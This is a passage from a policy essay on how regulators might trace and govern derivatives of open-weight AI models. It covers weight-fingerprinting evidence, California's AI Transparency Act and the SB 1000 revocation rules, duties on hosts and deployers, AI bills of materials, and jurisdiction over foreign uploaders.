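That comparison justified investigating the claim but didn't prove it. The method reduces billions of weights to one number per layer, and two curves that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whether or not the models are related. Similar designs or training methods might also produce similar curves. A match under the unit-by-unit method that Zhu and colleagues use is much stronger evidence that two models are related, because nothing in independent training would put thousands of units in the same order. Their second test can also compare models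 with different designs, as these two had.

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly in response, so that anyone can repeat a comparison and see the result next to the scores for unrelated models. An authority would need at least evidence it can check this way before it penalised a company for not declaring its base model. In the Pangu case, it would have had only one correlation from an anonymous group and a flat denial from Huawei.

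## Placing the duty on hosts, deployers and original developers

A regulator that can't find the maker of a derivative can usually find the company that trained the base model, the website that hosts the file, or a business that runs the model for customers. A law could put the duty on any of them, but they differ in how much they know about the derivative and how much control they have over it.

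### The case for regulating the original developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes three options governments have for dealing with risky modifications. Governments can regulate modifiers directly, make original developers reduce the risks of modification, or add no new rules and rely on guidance and ordinary liability law. Williams and colleagues expect duties on original developers to be necessary. Original developers generally have money and expertise, while modifiers range from individuals to multinationals and often know too little about the base model to judge the effects of their changes.

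Ignoring modifications altogether would leave a large gap. In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most techniques for improving a finished model raised its benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold. However, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was to blame.

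They also accept that original developers can't foresee every modification, and that a regulator with power only over those developers couldn't step in when their safeguards failed. This is a bigger problem for open weights than for closed models. Before release, a developer can test how easily its safeguards can be removed, embed a fingerprint and choose a licence. After release, Alibaba, for example, knows little more about most Qwen derivatives than anyone who reads their Hugging Face pages. If the law required Alibaba to register them all, the company would mostly be copying other people's labels, some of which are wrong.

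Williams and colleagues would therefore place direct duties only on modifiers who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Those duties could include testing the modified model or reporting incidents.

### California's revocation rule

California's AI Transparency Act, a labelling law, makes original developers partly responsible for what other people do with their systems. Developers of systems that generate images, video or audio must put a hidden, machine-readable label in the output that gives the developer's name, the system's name and version, and the time. Text does not need a label.

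The Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and at first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. A developer that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the labelling function, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If the developer learned that a licensee had disabled the labels, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

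By then the state legislature was considering SB 1000, a bill to amend the Act. The June draft removed the user threshold and cut the deadline to 72 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, which lets people safely build on one another's work. The coalition proposed following an EU code of practice, which it said accepts a notice about good practice in the documentation.

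Kühn (2026) rejected this objection in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, published on the website of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software group. Permissive licences such as MIT allow a distributor to add terms, so a company could publish a model under MIT with a revocation clause. The GPL, which requires derivatives to carry the same terms, already ends for anyone who breaks it. Kühn also thought the dispute was irrelevant because the AI systems in wide use run on company servers and aren't free software.

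As Kühn says, a developer can choose different terms for a new release, but it can't add a revocation clause to copies that people already have. If the developer can revoke a model, users also lose the lasting permission they expect from an open licence. The claim about company servers doesn't fit open-weight image models such as Microsoft's Mage-Flow.

The final bill no longer made revocation compulsory, a requirement that had lasted about two months. Newsom signed it on 30 September (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), and it took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The table compares the three versions.

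| | Act from 2 August 2026 | June draft of SB 1000 | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Over a million monthly users | Any system publicly accessible in California | Any system publicly accessible in California |
| When licensing the system | Require the licensee to keep the labelling function | Require compliance and reserve a right to revoke | Tell the licensee about its duties under the Act |
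| On learning that a licensee broke the rules | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours if the licensee is identifiable | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours if the licensee is identifiable |
| What the licensee must then do | Stop using the system | Stop using or sharing it | After a notice, fix it or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |

If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must report it to California's Attorney General, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Together, the two deadlines give a licensee at most seven days after the developer discovers the problem.

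This largely answers the licensing objection, because a developer can now send a notice without changing the licence. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute. An Apache licence sets out what the copyright owner allows, but it doesn't exempt anyone from state law.

The reports to the Attorney General are the Act's closest equivalent to a filing about derivatives, but they will probably be rare. The Act states that developers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees, so a developer that never looks at derivatives of its model will seldom have anything to report. It is also unclear whether a pseudonymous Hugging Face account counts as an "identifiable" licensee. The developer could post a message on the account's page, but it would have no name to give the Attorney General.

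### How well licence terms travel

A legislature could also pass on a registration duty through licences. The original developer would add a term requiring every modifier to register, and each modifier would include the same term in its own licence. Many modifiers would probably drop the term, given the drift towards permissive licences on Hugging Face described earlier.

Even a modest rate of loss compounds. If 80% of modifiers at each step kept the filing term, about 33% of the models five steps from the base would still carry it (0.8<sup>5</sup>). The 80% is illustrative, but some family trees on Hugging Face do reach that depth.

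Under the Apache 2.0 licence, everyone who receives a copy of a model gets permission directly from the original developer as well as from later contributors. Alibaba therefore licenses its Apache 2.0 models to many people it does not know about. It could put a notice in its documentation, but someone who downloads a merged model three steps removed from the original may never read it.

A licence term also has legal force only if the developer owns something to license, and courts have not settled whether model weights can be copyrighted. Even if they can, the owner has to enforce the term, and a developer such as Alibaba would have little reason to sue a hobbyist for failing to register a model with an American regulator.

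### California's duty on hosts

A host knows more about derivatives than the original developer. It has each uploader's account details, the upload date, the declared base model and the file itself, and it can refuse or remove an upload. California added a duty for hosts to its AI Transparency Act in October 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). From 1 January 2027, a host may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't label its output as required, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

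The Act defines a host as a website or application that offers source code or model weights for download "by a resident of the state", whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum size, so it covers both Hugging Face and a university's download page.

SB 1000 greatly widened this duty without changing its wording. Before, the duty would have covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Now the labelling rules apply to anyone who produces a system that is publicly accessible in California, so the host's duty extends to a hobbyist's fine-tune of an image generator. The hobbyist must also offer a free tool for checking the labels, but can link to somebody else's tool if it works with those labels.

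The main limit is the word "knowingly", which California's Penal Code defines as knowledge of the facts, whether or not the person knows that the act is illegal. A court might read it the same way here. Hugging Face would then be liable if it knew that a particular model's images carried no label, even if it had never heard of the Act, but not just because its 3 million models included some like that. It could learn about one from a complaint, from an uploader who advertises that a model leaves no watermark, or from its own tests.

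The knowledge requirement gives hosts a reason not to test. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but declining to inspect thousands of new files a day is hardly suspicious. Hosts will probably wait for credible complaints, as they do with copyright. The requirement also makes the law easier to defend against a challenge based on *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case.

It is less clear what a compliant set of weights would look like. In many systems a separate program adds the label after the model has made the image, and downloaders can leave that program out, as they can with many text watermarks. The Act requires a label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only "to the extent it is technically feasible". Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, acknowledged that some marking methods can't yet withstand deliberate attack, according to the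 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The Act could be read as excusing most open-weight models through the feasibility clause, or as requiring hosts to remove many ordinary image models once they know how those models work.

The penalties may be light for hosts. Under the Act as it stood in August, violators owed $5,000 per violation. Each day counted as a new violation for developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, according to TechInformed, but hosts were not on that list. A developer whose unlabelled model stayed online for 30 days would have risked $150,000.

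Hosts may also have a federal defence under Section 230, a 1996 statute that generally prevents states from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Hugging Face could argue that an uploader's weights are such information. California could answer that its rule concerns what a product does rather than publishing. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers model weights.

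### Foreign hosts and file sharing

ModelScope is a host under the Californian definition if California residents can download weights from it, because the definition doesn't depend on where the site is. If Hugging Face removed an image model after a complaint, a copy could well remain on ModelScope, as the takedowns described earlier suggest. Hosts could also keep a model up but block Californian internet addresses. Users can get around such a block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from elsewhere.

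BitTorrent is a harder case because no website holds the weights. A site that lists the link might count as making the weights available, and on a very literal reading the file-sharing application might too. But the application's developer normally doesn't know what its users share, and a private individual who shares a file is neither a website nor an application.

A registration duty could require much simpler information from hosts than the labelling rule does. A law could require hosts to make uploaders either fill in the base-model field, which most now leave blank, or state that the model has no parent. This would take the site little work and each uploader a minute, and officials could consult the field without running their own register.

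Uploaders who wanted to deceive the host would still enter the wrong base model. The host could check its most downloaded models by comparing weights, but it would learn nothing about models that companies keep private or people share elsewhere. A federal rule of this kind would avoid the conflict between Section 230 and state law, although uploaders could still object to compelled disclosure.

### What three American companies showed Congress

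A business that runs a model at least knows which file it downloaded or which supplier it pays. In April 2026, two US House committees began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, and examined written answers and internal evaluation records. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

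In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy, but that much of the use was hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products that don't disclose its origin. The chairmen compared this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace. That equipment was easier to find than a model inside a product, because officials could locate the radios on mobile-phone towers.

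The Republican chairmen were making a case against Chinese technology, and three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. But the chairmen's account of the tracking problem is plausible, and it fits Composer 2, where outsiders had to work out which base model was used. The committees could ask the companies directly.

The report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Smalley lists an "AI bill of materials" among the 12 recommendations. Software companies already use "bill of materials" to mean a list of a program's components, which customers can check to see whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. For a chatbot, the list could name the model, its version and the base model it came from.

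A duty to keep such a list would serve much of the purpose of a register. If a backdoor were found in a Qwen model, a company could search its own records and replace the affected derivatives. The company wouldn't necessarily have to file the list with anyone. Officials could ask for it when they had a reason to, which would avoid the routine mass collection that the Supreme Court rejected in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*.

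The list would be only as accurate as the company's information. A firm that downloads a merge knows what the uploader wrote on the page, and could also check the weights in a few minutes with a tool like modelDNA. A firm that buys software from a supplier that rents its model from another company would depend on both to pass the information along. Neither criminals nor individuals who run models on their own computers would keep a list.

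### Federal suppliers and cloud companies

The committees also recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The government has unusual leverage over its own suppliers because it can require disclosure in the contract and demand the weights for testing, even if the supplier would never publish them. The supplier is responsible for whatever it delivers, so the government doesn't need to find the derivative's maker.

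The ban could make the bill of materials less reliable. The ban would need a rule for whether a heavily retrained derivative such as Composer 2 still counts as a Chinese model. A supplier that could lose a contract over its model's origins would have good reason not to investigate them, or to use a vague label. Requiring disclosure without automatically excluding the product would probably produce more honest answers.

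Cloud companies don't always know which models their customers are running. A company that sells access to a particular model, as Fireworks AI did with Kimi, knows what it is running and who the customer is. But a company that only rents out chips normally can't see which weights a customer loads, though it knows who the customer is. It couldn't easily recognise the three-hour fine-tuning job described earlier among the other jobs on its machines, and inspecting customers' files would raise serious privacy problems.

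A duty on companies that serve models could therefore cover many commercial uses at once. For companies that rent out chips, a duty to keep customer records seems more realistic than a duty to register models. A duty on either kind of company would not affect a quantised copy on someone's laptop.

### The industry's case against broad limits

More than 250 organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter dated 24 July that argues for leaving open weights largely alone. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and GitHub. DoorDash also signed, while the House committees were investigating the use of Chinese models.

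The letter's signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can adapt open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They add that customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. They warn that premature restrictions would weaken competition and push development overseas.

They also argue that open weights improve security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models, and because more people can find faults in a model anyone can examine. Closed models, they say, can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and defend distillation as a normal technique that lawmakers shouldn't confuse with unlawful copying.

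Many signatories make money from open models by selling chips, hosting files or building products, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. The arguments are strong against a ban or a general licence, and much weaker against asking a business to record which model it runs, a measure the letter doesn't discuss. The signatories concede that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", which is a reason to keep such records.

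In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) proposes a more useful principle, that obligations should depend on what each person knows and controls. Slater also argues that developers of open software shouldn't have to monitor everyone who uses it. California lawmakers took roughly this approach when they revised a law requiring operating systems to report a user's age range. The revised bill exempted those who distribute an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. SB 1000 has no such exemption for people who publish weights, although it does relieve them of any duty to monitor licensees.

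Under Slater's principle, the deployer must record a derivative model's use, and the host could be required to ask about its base model. The original developer would mainly have to describe its own model accurately.

### People and hosts outside the state

The AI Transparency Act applies to anyone whose generative system is publicly accessible in California, so its terms cover a pseudonymous uploader in Brazil. But under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state court generally has power over a defendant only if the defendant has deliberately dealt with the state in a way connected to the case. Posting a file that people everywhere can download is usually not enough by itself.

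A commercial host is an easier target. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit allowed a Californian to sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California for installing tracking software on his phone when he bought something online. Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else, but the court held that a company doesn't have to single out the state to be sued there. A foreign site that knowingly sends large numbers of files to Californian customers might also be open to suit in the state.

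A national registration law could cover more people abroad than a state law could, if Congress wrote it that way. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on state courts don't apply in the same way when a federal statute brings foreign defendants before a federal court.

A government that wins its case may still be unable to collect a fine abroad, because courts generally won't collect another country's fines. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable, and the case ended in 2006 without a clear answer. Long before then, Yahoo had banned most such items from its auctions. A foreign host with American customers or assets may likewise comply to protect its business, but a hobbyist with neither doesn't have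 that reason to comply.

The Constitution also limits what one state can regulate outside its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms affected were in other states. A state may regulate what people sell within its borders even if producers elsewhere have to change their methods. California can therefore make a good case for regulating models that people download or use there.

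A state has a weaker case when all the relevant activity happens outside its borders. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required a 5% royalty for the artist when a Californian resold a work of art, and struck down the part that applied to sales outside the state. The host definition has a similar flaw because it refers to downloads by a resident of the state. Read literally, it includes a Californian on holiday in Paris who downloads a model from a French website. A court could avoid the problem by applying the rule only to downloads in California.

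The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there whom officials can contact. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, so the requirement doesn't cover nearly all makers of derivatives. China can block a foreign site, as it does with Hugging Face. This keeps most users away from unfiled models without officials having to find the makers, but it also blocks everything else on the site.

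### One derivative from upload to use

Suppose in February 2027 someone in Brazil fine-tunes an open-weight speech model built on Qwen. The fine-tune doesn't label its audio. Its maker publishes it on ModelScope under a pseudonym, a stranger copies it to Hugging Face, and a Texas company uses that copy to answer calls from customers, including some in California.

| What happens | Duty on paper | Whether anyone could enforce it |
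|---|---|---|
| The Brazilian uploads the model | California requires the uploader to make the system label its audio, as far as that is feasible | Almost certainly not, because nobody knows who the uploader is |
| The original developer hears about it | It must end the licence or send a notice within 72 hours, if it knows of the breach and can identify the uploader | Unlikely here; the developer has no duty to look |
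| A stranger copies the file to Hugging Face | Probably none for the stranger, who only copied the model; Hugging Face may not knowingly offer it | Yes, once Hugging Face knows that the audio has no label, unless Section 230 or the feasibility clause protects it |
| The company puts the model on its phone line | The company has arguably produced a system accessible in California and must label the audio | Yes |
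| The company sells the service to a federal agency | None yet; under the House proposals, it would have to list the model and might have to replace it | Yes, if the government adopts them |

The uploader owes the first duty, but nobody can enforce it. Hugging Face is the first party California could realistically pursue, and only after a complaint or some other warning. If nobody complains, the first duty with any practical effect is the company's duty to label its audio. The label has to identify the company and its phone system but not Qwen or the Brazilian fine-tune, so even full compliance would leave no record of where the model came from.

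If the derivative were a text chatbot, the labelling duties would not apply to anyone in the chain. The first duty likely to affect the company would then be AB 2013's training-data summary, if the company counts as having made or substantially modified a system. The company would have to describe data that it never saw and that someone it can't identify chose.
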